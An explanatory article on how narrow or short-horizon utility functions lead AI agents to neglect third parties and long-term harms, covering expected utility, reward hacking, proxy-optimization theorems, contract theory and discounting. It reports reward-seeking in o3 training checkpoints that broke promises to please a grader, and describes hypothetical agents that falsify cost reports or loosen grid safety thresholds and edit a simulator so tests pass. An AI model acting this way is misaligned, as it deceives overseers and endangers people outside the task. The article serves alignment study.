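# Short-sighted and narrowly self-interested utility functions in AI agents, and the long-term and external effects they neglect

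## What makes a utility function short-sighted or narrowly self-interested?

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks, such as ordering supplies, writing and running code, or drawing up a factory's timetable, with little step-by-step direction. It acts on behalf of a person or organization, which economists call the principal. A common way to describe such an agent is to assume that it has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and that it tries to make that number as high as possible on average. A consequence that doesn't change the number therefore has no effect on the agent's choice. The function is narrowly self-interested if it counts only the payoff of the agent or its principal, and short-sighted if it counts only what happens soon.

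"On average" has an exact meaning here. An agent rarely knows what its action will lead to, so it weights each possible outcome by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act $A$ as

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The entry's example is an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella therefore scores 5, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Now replace the utilities 5, 0 and 10 with 4, 2 and 8. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, yet leaving the umbrella wins by 4.4 to 4. So it matters how far apart the outcomes lie as well as how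 they rank. A designer can put an explosion at the very bottom of an agent's ranking and still put it so little below a late delivery that a small chance of an explosion hardly ever changes what the agent does.

Maximizing expected utility does not make an agent selfish; any narrowness comes from the particular utility function that somebody wrote or trained. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who prefers giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners can still maximize expected utility. The Alignment Forum's entry *utility function* explains that utility only measures how strongly an agent pursues something, such as chocolate ice cream, relative to other things, and is not a separate substance that the agent is after. The entry also distinguishes expected utility from utilitarianism, the moral doctrine on which everyone's welfare counts.

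Still, the narrow version is the usual starting point. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, writes the standard decision as a choice of the lottery $L$ (a list of outcomes with their probabilities) that maximizes $E[U(L)]$, and notes the implicit assumption that the outcomes affect only the agent that chooses. To drop this assumption, he subtracts a term $C(L)$ for costs to others and maximizes $E[U(L)-C(L)]$. He calls finding $C(L)$ a formidable problem.

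$C(L)$ stands for external effects, which are harms or benefits to anyone whose interests the utility function does not count. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies. Its purchase changes the vendor's order book, a rival's revenue and, if the item matters for safety, the risk to workers. None of these parties took part in the decision to let the agent place orders.

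An agent's horizon, meaning how far ahead consequences count, depends mostly on its training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical score, the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. One training run of a task is an episode, and nothing that happens after the episode ends gets a score. If engineers train a scheduling agent on episodes of thirty simulated days, its reward has a horizon of at most thirty days, unless they add an estimate of what comes later.

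### Three omissions and three shortcuts

Suppose an agent schedules work at a chemical plant for its principal, the company that operates the plant. The agent can take three shortcuts, each of which would save the company $10,000 this year.

The agent can run the loudest machines at night, when electricity is cheap. The neighbours lose sleep today, a harm valued at 15. It can clean the tanks less carefully, so that solvent seeps into the ground under the plant and the operator has to pay 40 to remove it in twenty years. Or it can skip the test of a safety valve. This creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion this year that would cost the operator 50,000, an expected loss of 50.

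With the whole bill added up (and no discount for the delay), none of these is worth doing. Night running comes to 10 − 15 = −5, the seepage to −30 and the skipped test to −40. To see how an agent could take all three anyway, write the full sum out over people $i$, years $t$ and outcomes $o$:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o}P_A(o)\sum_{i}\sum_{t}v_{i,t}(o)$$

Here $v_{i,t}(o)$ is what person $i$ gains or loses in year $t$ if outcome $o$ occurs. Counting only the operator leaves out the neighbours' loss of 15, counting only the current year leaves out the later loss of 40, and ignoring every outcome less likely than 1 in 100 leaves out the explosion. Each of these restrictions turns exactly one shortcut from a loss into a gain of 10.

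| What the function counts | Night running | Seepage | Skipped valve test | What the agent does | Full result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only, this year, likely outcomes | +10 | +10 | +10 | takes all three | −75 |
| The same, plus neighbours | −5 | +10 | +10 | seepage, skipped test | −70 |
| The same, plus later years | +10 | −30 | +10 | night running, skipped test | −45 |
| The same, plus unlikely outcomes | +10 | +10 | −40 | night running, seepage | −35 |
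| Everyone, all years, all outcomes | −5 | −30 | −40 | takes none | 0 |

Correcting one omission leaves the other two in place. The omission that affects the neighbours will probably be corrected first, because they are awake and can phone to complain. In this example, that correction helps the least, improving the full result from −75 to −70.

In the example, the operator pays for both the clean-up and the explosion, which keeps the three omissions separate. Real harms often combine them. If the solvent reached the neighbours' wells, the harm would fall on other people and come late. A function that counted neighbours only this year, or later years only for the operator, would miss it. An unlikely accident decades from now that harmed people outside the site would be missed by a function that ignored any one of the three, whether later effects, effects on other people or unlikely events.

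Adding the neighbours' 15 to the operator's 10 also assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no clear way to do this if utility measures only what each person prefers. Stating everything in money avoids the problem but doesn't solve it. A function can also neglect a cost by shrinking it instead of leaving it out. A discount factor can shrink the 40, a cap on losses the 50,000, and a low weight on other people the 15.

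Naudé argues that an agent should ignore outcomes with very small probabilities, since otherwise anyone who promised it an enormous payoff at negligible odds could dictate its behaviour. That worry is fair for negligible odds, but one in a thousand is not negligible, since a company that skipped the test at a thousand such plants should expect about one explosion.

Researchers on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward it was given but badly on the one its designers meant, call functions like the plant's "hackable". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports a 2022 definition that applies to any proxy, meaning the incomplete objective that an agent gets in place of everything its designers care about. A proxy is hackable if it scores one way of behaving strictly higher than another that is strictly better by the true reward. The operator's function is hackable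 because it scores taking all three shortcuts at +30 and taking none at 0, while the full sum puts them at −75 and 0. Each function in the table with only one repair is hackable as well.

### Neglect, ignorance and ill will

The plant agent neglects its neighbours, and people easily confuse neglect with other faults that need different remedies. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a much-cited paper on AI accidents, described neglect well when it said that an objective concerning one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" over the rest. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) quotes the passage and then restates it, "in plain terms", as a worry about agents that lack the capability to estimate how their actions affect a wider community. That is a different fault, because an agent can accurately forecast the noise in every bedroom and still run the machines if its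 utility function gives the noise no weight.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), classifies failures of prediction as "mistakes". Its example is an agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by overloading it. To tell whether an agent is ignorant of a harm or has a utility function that leaves the harm out, we can imagine giving it a correct forecast. It would change its plan if ignorance was the problem, and carry on if the utility function was. The plan lists better AI capabilities among the remedies for mistakes, which makes sense for the grid, but a more capable scheduler at the chemical plant would only be better at finding savings.

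To test the plant agent for ill will, we can offer it a quiet schedule that saves 11 instead of 10. A neglectful agent would take it, since it has nothing against the neighbours, while an agent that wanted them to suffer would give up the extra 1. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) similarly distinguishes benign operators, whose agents do harm by accident, from malicious ones, who deploy an agent in order to do harm. One of its benign cases is a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's server, unintentionally degrading the service for everyone else who uses it.

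Neglect fits awkwardly into the scheme of Shah and colleagues, who sort risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. Besides mistakes they have misuse, where a user instructs the system to do harm; misalignment, where the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend; and structural risks, which arise among many parties with no single one at fault. Suppose the plant agent can predict the neighbours' lost sleep and the developer never gave the neighbours a thought. Nobody ordered the harm, and the agent did not lack the information. Whether it went against the developer's intent is anyone's guess, because on this point the developer had none. (Shah and colleagues do say that their areas are not exhaustive.)

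A trained model's values can also differ from its reward. The discussion so far has treated the written function and the agent's actual aim as the same, but training does not guarantee that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead. The two behaviours looked alike during training. The same could happen at the plant even with a flawless reward. Suppose the reward subtracts the neighbours' losses, but electricity happens to be cheapest at midday in every training episode. The agent may learn to run the loud machines when power is cheap, and then run them at night if a new tariff makes power cheapest then. Adding the neighbours' losses to the reward would not help, because the reward already includes them.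 Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and the remedy is to change the training cases.

### Whose self-interest?

"Self-interest" can mean two different things when applied to an AI agent. The agent may serve only its principal, as a lawyer or broker might, or it may pursue its own reward, even if that harms the principal.

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI agent, unlike an employee, has no inherent values, and that its "values" are just the objective function people programmed into it. If that were entirely right, an agent's narrow self-interest could only mean service to its principal. Experiments by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI suggest that it is not entirely right. They took intermediate versions of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused training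 run with no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swaps the two preferences. Finally, they gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

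A version from late in the training run broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's behavior therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader, and training had apparently increased that dependence. These results come from one environment and from unfinished versions, not the model that OpenAI released, so they show that reward-seeking can arise but provide little evidence of how common it is in products.

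At the plant, the two kinds of self-interest would soon lead to different behaviour. An agent that served its operator's interests would save the operator money and let the neighbours lose sleep. One that pursued its own score would avoid disturbing the neighbours as long as it believed the grader counted their lost sleep. If the grader only read the monthly cost report, the agent might also falsify the report, which would harm the operator too.

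### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) defines an AI system as directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the principal, regardless of how it affects other parties. A system is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

They use two versions of a story to show the difference between direct and social alignment. In both, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximize user engagement on a social network, and the model increases political polarization. The software and the damage are the same, but Mark's reaction differs. In the first version, he is dismayed, and direct alignment has failed because he gave the model too narrow a goal. In the second, he learns of the polarization and does not change course. The model does what its operator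 wants, so the failure is one of social alignment.

This distinction separates the plant's three omissions. If the operator does not care about the neighbours, running at night is a failure of social alignment only. The seepage and the skipped valve test are failures of direct alignment, because the operator will bear the consequences and presumably would rather not. But an operator that plans to sell the plant in five years, to a buyer who does not test the soil, may be content with the seepage.

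Social alignment permits some harm to bystanders, people who are neither the agent nor its principal. If night running harmed the neighbours by 5 instead of 15, the total would be +5, and a society that simply added up gains and losses would allow it. Korinek and Balwit give the example of two fiercely competing corporations, each with an AI system that does the other corporation a great deal of damage. Most societies permit this as long as consumers benefit and nobody breaks the law. Korinek and Balwit also concede that society has no complete ranking of outcomes for a system to follow, because people disagree. In practice, they ask that a system not contradict the rankings that people generally agree on.

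The word "aligned" is ambiguous unless we specify whose intentions an agent is aligned with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". By that definition, the plant agent is aligned with some of these groups and misaligned with others.

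Korinek and Balwit describe two ways for a society to close the gap. One is to bind the operator and rely on it to pass the constraint on to the agent. If a court makes the plant pay the neighbours their 15, running at night costs the operator a net 5, and a directly aligned agent will stop doing it. But the court has to know whom to charge. In the price-monitoring case from *Who Owns This Agent?*, the company whose server is affected can observe the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it.

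Society can also put norms on the AI system itself, and a developer can do something similar on its own initiative. One example is the guidance for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces. When the wishes of operators or users conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what clients want but will not violate the safety codes that protect others. The guidance generally holds behaviour nobody requested to a higher standard than behaviour an operator or user explicitly asked for. If the agent came up with night running by itself while looking for savings, the stricter standard would apply.

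## Why does an optimizer damage what its utility function leaves out?

An optimizer can damage things without being hostile to them, because it gives no weight to anything its utility function leaves out. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, observed that an indifferent agent might cause major disruption to its surroundings for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". Their example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because going around it would take longer and the robot's reward doesn't depend on the vase.

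An optimizer does damage partly by accident. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average for this reason. An optimizer also does damage systematically, because the things it ignores use resources that it wants. The vase takes up floor space on the robot's quickest route. At the chemical plant, running the machines at night makes production cheaper but keeps the neighbours awake. An agent that counts only the electricity bill would run them all night, even if this saved only a cent rather than $10,000.

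### A model with a shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this argument into a mathematical model. A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, one for each attribute that a human cares about. The human's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute. A second function, $C(s)$, represents a state's demands on limited resources and also strictly increases with every attribute. Only states with $C(s)\le 0$ are feasible. Each attribute $s_i$ has a lower bound $b_i$.

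The human can change the world only through a robot. Describing all $L$ attributes is too hard, so the human names only $J<L$ of them and gives the robot a proxy utility function $\tilde U$ that depends only on those. The robot then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible, or keeps raising it forever if it has no upper bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot works, so their results don't depend on the optimization method.

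Suppose that the proxy is continuous and rises strictly with each named attribute. By Theorem 1, if the robot's path settles at some state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k=b_k\quad\text{for every unmentioned attribute } k.$$

Every attribute that the human left out ends at its minimum. If some unmentioned attribute $k$ ended above its minimum, the robot could lower it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. This would free some resources, since $C$ rises strictly with every attribute, and the robot could use them to raise a named attribute by a small amount $\delta$. The new state would be feasible and have higher proxy utility, because the proxy rises with the named attribute and does not depend on $k$. So $s^*$ would not be the best state for the proxy, and the robot would not have settled there. The argument holds however small $\delta$ is and however much the human valued what was lost, which expresses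 in symbols the "tiny advantage" that Amodei and colleagues describe.

### The content recommender

As an illustration, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take a system that recommends content on a social network. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and their utility is the plain sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited room, which the model represents by the constraint

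$$s_A^2+s_B^2+s_C^2+s_D^2\le 100.$$

Revenue is easy to measure, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the proxy and leave out two other attributes, one of which is community well-being.

All four lower bounds are zero, because below zero the squares would start to grow again and $C$ would no longer rise with each attribute. The network starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where it is varied and pleasant but earns almost nothing. The squares already sum to 100, so the robot can raise A and B only by lowering C and D. If it raises the first two equally and lowers the other two equally, the network changes as follows.

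| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy utility, A + B | True utility | Price in C and D of one more unit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 0.14 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 | 0.47 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 7 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 | – |

At the start, everyone benefits because the robot gives up only a seventh of a unit of diversity for each unit of revenue. By (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange rate has risen to one for one, and true utility is 20, the most that the budget allows. After that, the robot's trades do harm, and the last ones do the most. Between the final two rows, it gives up the remaining 2 units of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 of proxy utility. Proxy utility rises throughout, so someone who watched only that score would not notice that the gains had turned into losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted every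 pair of attributes that the designers might have chosen for the proxy, and in their example every pair ends in a net loss.

A fall from 16 to 14.1 is bad but hardly ruinous. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss can be as large as you like. Consider the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least $u$ to the human:

$$\{s: C(s)\le 0\ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\}.$$

This set is compact for every number $u$ if and only if, for every $u$, every proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute $k$, there is a value $B$ such that optimization eventually drives true utility down to $u$ or lower whenever $b_k<B$. Compact here means that the set contains its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction, so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$.

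A two-attribute example illustrates the conditions. Utility is $x+y$, the constraint is $e^x+e^y\le 2$, and the robot starts at (0, 0), the best feasible state. A robot that maximizes $x$ will lower $y$ as far as it can, even though $x$ can never get past about 0.69. If the lower bound on $y$ is −1, true utility ends at about −0.5. With a bound of −10 it ends at about −9.3, and with −1,000 at about −999.3. If the constraint is instead $x+y\le 0$, $x$ and $y$ always trade one for one. The set is no longer compact, and the robot does no net harm however far it goes. The theorem therefore requires trades that get worse as they continue. This requirement is mild, since most goods matter less to people the more of them they have.

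### Where the argument weakens

All of this depends on competition between attributes. If the recommender has two separate budgets, $s_A^2+s_B^2\le 50$ and $s_C^2+s_D^2\le 98$, it will move from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 5, 7, 7), worth 24, and have no reason to lower diversity or well-being. Attributes can also support each other. If miserable users log off, advertising revenue falls along with well-being, so the recommender will maintain well-being as long as doing so helps revenue. The model rules this out because lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others.

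How often the premise holds probably depends on what the agent can do. A recommender can only replace one use of a screen with another. An agent that can hire, buy and sell can convert almost anything with a price into whatever its proxy measures, so it can sacrifice far more of the world to raise that proxy.

Weak optimization is a better defence than it may look. If the designers had stopped the recommender halfway, they would have gained 4 and lost nothing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a general version, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies (ways of behaving) to maximize

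$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r]-d_{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $P_0$ is a harmless starting distribution and $d_{KL}$ measures how far $P$ has moved away from it. The number $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. However little information the designer can convey about the true reward, there is some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ with which the agent does better than the starting distribution. (This requires that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.) Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning, or stop the training early.

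The proof doesn't specify which $\lambda$ to use. To stop the recommender at 20, someone has to know the true utility, and if they could measure that, they would hardly need a proxy. The effect of optimization also depends on the starting point. A little optimization helps from (1, 1, 7, 7) because the network had neglected revenue, but even the first step does harm from (5, 5, 5, 5).

Losses may also be limited, since a community cannot be worse than completely miserable. The unlimited losses of Theorem 2 require lower bounds that can be arbitrarily low, an assumption that Marklund and colleagues drop. Their true reward always lies between −1 and 1, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold no higher than what an agent could expect to achieve with no knowledge of its environment. In one of their hypothetical cases, a coding agent that maintains the software of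 a power grid leaves the grid company worse off than an agent that did nothing. The coding agent earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

They also estimate how much a designer would have to tell such an agent to keep it safe. Under their assumptions, the information $I$ that the proxy carries about the true reward must satisfy

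$$I\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\;d_{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\big).$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, and $q$ is roughly the true reward from optimizing an arbitrary objective (the reward's mean plus half its standard deviation). $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome if it tried, and $\mathrm{Bern}$ denotes a coin flip with the stated probability of heads. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for their coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

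Those magnitudes are much less certain than the inequality. With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $q=0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. It reaches terabytes only if $p$ is far smaller or if nearly every outcome of an arbitrary objective is worthless. The main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences have more pattern than that, so a designer who has explained that a blackout in March is bad doesn't have to explain separately that one in April is bad. The paper relaxes this assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, and argues that the bound would stay very large.

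### Naming everything

One objection is that real proxies seldom drop some attributes and keep the rest intact. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives everyday examples of proxies, such as test scores for education and step counts for health. A test score is a simplified measure, but it probably responds a little to most of what makes a school good. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) reports that Neth found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model insightful but too limited in the proxies it considers, since a proxy can depend on every attribute and still be simpler than the real utility function.

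Cross and colleagues found that a proxy can fail even when it includes every attribute humans care about. Suppose that the feasible states are bounded and that the agent's utility function rises with each of these attributes but trades them off at different rates than humans do. The agent will then end up somewhere on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. But for any point on the frontier, however little humans value it, some proxy of this kind leads the agent there. Their example is a restaurant agent whose utility rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some strictly increasing utility functions, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction altogether.

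In the recommender example, the worst point on the frontier is (10, 0, 0, 0), which is all revenue and has a true utility of 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes but weights revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the others ends at about 10.3, worse than the 14.1 of the proxy that left two attributes out. But the error in the weights has to be enormous for a proxy that includes every attribute to do this badly. If the designers give diversity and well-being half their correct weight, the robot ends at 19.0, and even a tenth of the correct weight yields 15.5. At least in this example, a rough guess at the weight of a neglected attribute is much better than a weight of zero. Cross and colleagues say clearly that they prove only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

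### Two remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies of their own. The first lets the reward refer to the full state of the world. The robot still improves only the $J$ named attributes, but it must hold all the unmentioned ones at their starting values $s_K^{(0)}$, and its proxy becomes

$$\tilde U(s_J)=U\big(s_J,\,s_K^{(0)}\big).$$

Since the unmentioned attributes can't move, the proxy equals the true utility in every state that the robot can reach, and a gain in one is a gain in the other. The catch is that the robot has to hold constant a presumably long list of attributes that nobody has written down. (An impact penalty, which docks the robot's reward for changing the world, is one attempt to approximate this.)

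The restriction can also prevent improvement. From (1, 1, 7, 7), a recommender that may not change diversity or well-being can do nothing, because those two already take up 98 of the 100 units in the budget. The total stays at 16 instead of reaching 20. If the network started at (1, 1, 5, 5), with almost half the budget unused, the same recommender would go straight to (5, 5, 5, 5).

In the second remedy, the human inspects the state at regular intervals and sends the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Inspection alone guarantees nothing. Between two inspections a robot might destroy a vast amount of some unmentioned attribute for a sliver of proxy utility, and against a robot like that the human's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from unmentioned attributes only as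 far as the proxy gains by it. The human then names the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on attribute $i$. By Theorem 3, any increase in this proxy also increases true utility, provided that the world stays close enough to where it was when the human chose.

For the recommender, the sensitivity of each attribute is $1/(2s_i)$. At (1, 1, 7, 7) it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to choose revenue and engagement at that moment. The same choice would be wrong at (7, 7, 1, 1), where the sensitivities are reversed. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, so the guarantee no longer holds and the human should switch the robot off.

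The two remedies also work together. At each step, the human names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the robot balances revenue against diversity and reaches (5, 1, 5, 7), where utility is 18. Then it balances engagement against well-being, which raises utility to 20. If $U$ is concave and $C$ convex (roughly, each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and uses more resources), this procedure converges to the best feasible state.

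Updating the proxy demands a lot of the human, who must judge how much community well-being currently matters, even though the designers omitted it because it was so hard to measure. The robot must also change the world slowly relative to the inspections and must not interfere with them. The proof of Theorem 1 holds no matter who values the omitted attribute, so it applies to the neighbours' sleep as well as to the operator's soil. But updating depends heavily on who values the attribute, because the human must care about the loss to correct it. An operator who lives across town and sleeps undisturbed has little reason to send the plant agent a new proxy.

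### The parallel with incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars faced much the same problem long before reinforcement learning existed. An employer would like a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world, but such contracts are practically impossible to write. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

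Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in reward functions. Neither people who draft contracts nor people who design rewards can think of every contingency, and in reward design this leads to negative side effects. Careful drafting and careful engineering both cost money. Contracts omit what a court could not verify, just as reward functions omit what no known method can train. Sometimes the parties to a contract leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, and a designer may likewise plan to revise the reward later. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The 2025 paper *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* applies the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of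 input and output.

In contract theory, economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a principal who can measure only part of a job can do better by weakening the reward for that part. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be the better contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest the same approach for a self-driving car whose designers can reward speed reliably but courtesy to other drivers only unreliably. A weaker reward for speed can allow the reward for courtesy to affect how the car drives.

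This advice needs care when applied to machines. Lowering a teacher's bonus works because she has other motives, which then count for more. Halving the content recommender's reward changes nothing, because the same state still scores highest. The car is different because its reward has a second term, for courtesy, which counts for more when the first is reduced. In the Goldilocks result, the pull towards the starting distribution acts as the second term.

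Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss giving the agent a broader stake, which economists call selling the firm to the agent. A system that tags photographs for a social network might be rewarded for the network's size and success in hiring, and penalized for bad publicity. Google's tagging algorithm once labelled Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all these measures. An agent with this reward would be less narrow than one that counts only correct tags, but it would still count harm to other people only as far as that harm also hurt the company.

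The surrounding society fills most gaps in human contracts. Suppose we hire a person to carry boxes and pay her by the box, and the contract doesn't mention vases. If a vase is in her way, she walks around it. Her contract has an implied term against breaking things, and if she ignores it she may have to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed. The robot's reward function has no implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can consult such outside norms, as a worker does. They think that writing a community's norms into the system is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because the right action depends so much on the circumstances. For example, if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

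Since that 2018 paper, language models have learned from a lot of text about manners, liability and other people's property, and a current model can usually work out that it should not break the vase. But the worker takes the detour because she would be worse off if she broke the implied term of her contract, and an agent's utility function may not include any such loss.

Even the implied term is of limited help if the vase belongs to the neighbours, because they are not part of the contract between the worker and the person who hired her. They depend mainly on liability law, which lets them claim for the vase whatever the contract contains.

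## Why do long-run effects count for so little?

A utility function can include a late cost and still give it almost no weight, because the usual ways of training an agent either discount late consequences or never score them. At the chemical plant, careless cleaning saves the operator 10 this year but leaves solvent in the ground that will cost 40 to clean up. Liability law helps the neighbours with a broken vase because they find the pieces the same day, whereas nobody will have to deal with the solvent until twenty years later.

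### The discounted sum

In reinforcement learning, rewards arrive step by step, and the standard objective adds them up with weights that fall over time:

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward counts. This is usually a poor strategy even for the agent itself because, as *AIXIjs* (2017) points out, taking the largest immediate reward often lowers the total reward.

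The discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon. A discounting agent values an endless reward of 1 per step as much as a non-discounting agent values the same reward for $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, the horizon is 100 steps. Value declines gradually, so a reward 100 steps away still keeps 37% of its value, but one 1,000 steps away keeps only about 0.004%. A harm 1,000 steps away has to be about 23,000 times as large as a benefit now to outweigh it.

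*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that hold all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total discount weight. For geometric discounting, this number is $\log_\gamma\varepsilon$, rounded up. At $\gamma=0.99$, the first 299 steps hold 95% of the weight and the first 459 hold 99%.

The calendar time this covers depends on the length of a step. If the plant agent makes one decision an hour, 100 steps are about four days. Twenty years are then roughly 175,000 steps, and the discounted value of the bill of 40 is a decimal with more than 700 zeros after the point. To discount by only 2% a year, an agent that decides hourly needs a $\gamma$ of about 0.9999977.

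It is easier to see what is at stake with yearly steps. At a discount rate of $\rho$ per year, a cost in $t$ years has the weight $1/(1+\rho)^t$, so $\gamma=1/(1+\rho)$. At 10% a year, the bill of 40 is worth 5.9 today. The agent compares this with the saving of 10 and takes the shortcut. At 2% the same bill is worth 26.9, and the agent cleans the tanks properly. The choice flips where $(1+\rho)^{20}=4$, at about 7.2% a year. In terms of the discount factor, an agent with $\gamma=0.93$ lets the solvent seep and an agent with $\gamma=0.94$ doesn't, though nobody who picked one of those numbers is likely to have been thinking about soil. (The same number also affects whether agents that meet repeatedly have reason to cooperate.)

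### Why engineers discount

Engineers need a discount factor partly to keep the total reward finite, and they rarely choose one to express a view about the future. In a task that never ends, the undiscounted sum of rewards can be infinite, and the agent cannot rank two plans that both score infinity. *Using Approximate Models in Robot Learning* (2019) therefore calls discounting essential in endless tasks but not strictly necessary in tasks that terminate. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward of at most 1 per step, no plan can score more than 100.

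Discounting also helps agents learn. An agent judges an action by estimating the rewards that follow it, but rewards hundreds of steps later mostly reflect other decisions and luck. A lower discount factor $\gamma$ leaves out much of that noise. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) examines several temporal-difference methods, which update the estimated value of one state from the estimated value of the next. It shows that lowering $\gamma$ in these methods is equivalent to adding a regularization term, a penalty that keeps the estimates from fitting chance patterns in the data. In the paper's experiments, the benefit depended strongly on how much data the agent had and how the data were distributed.

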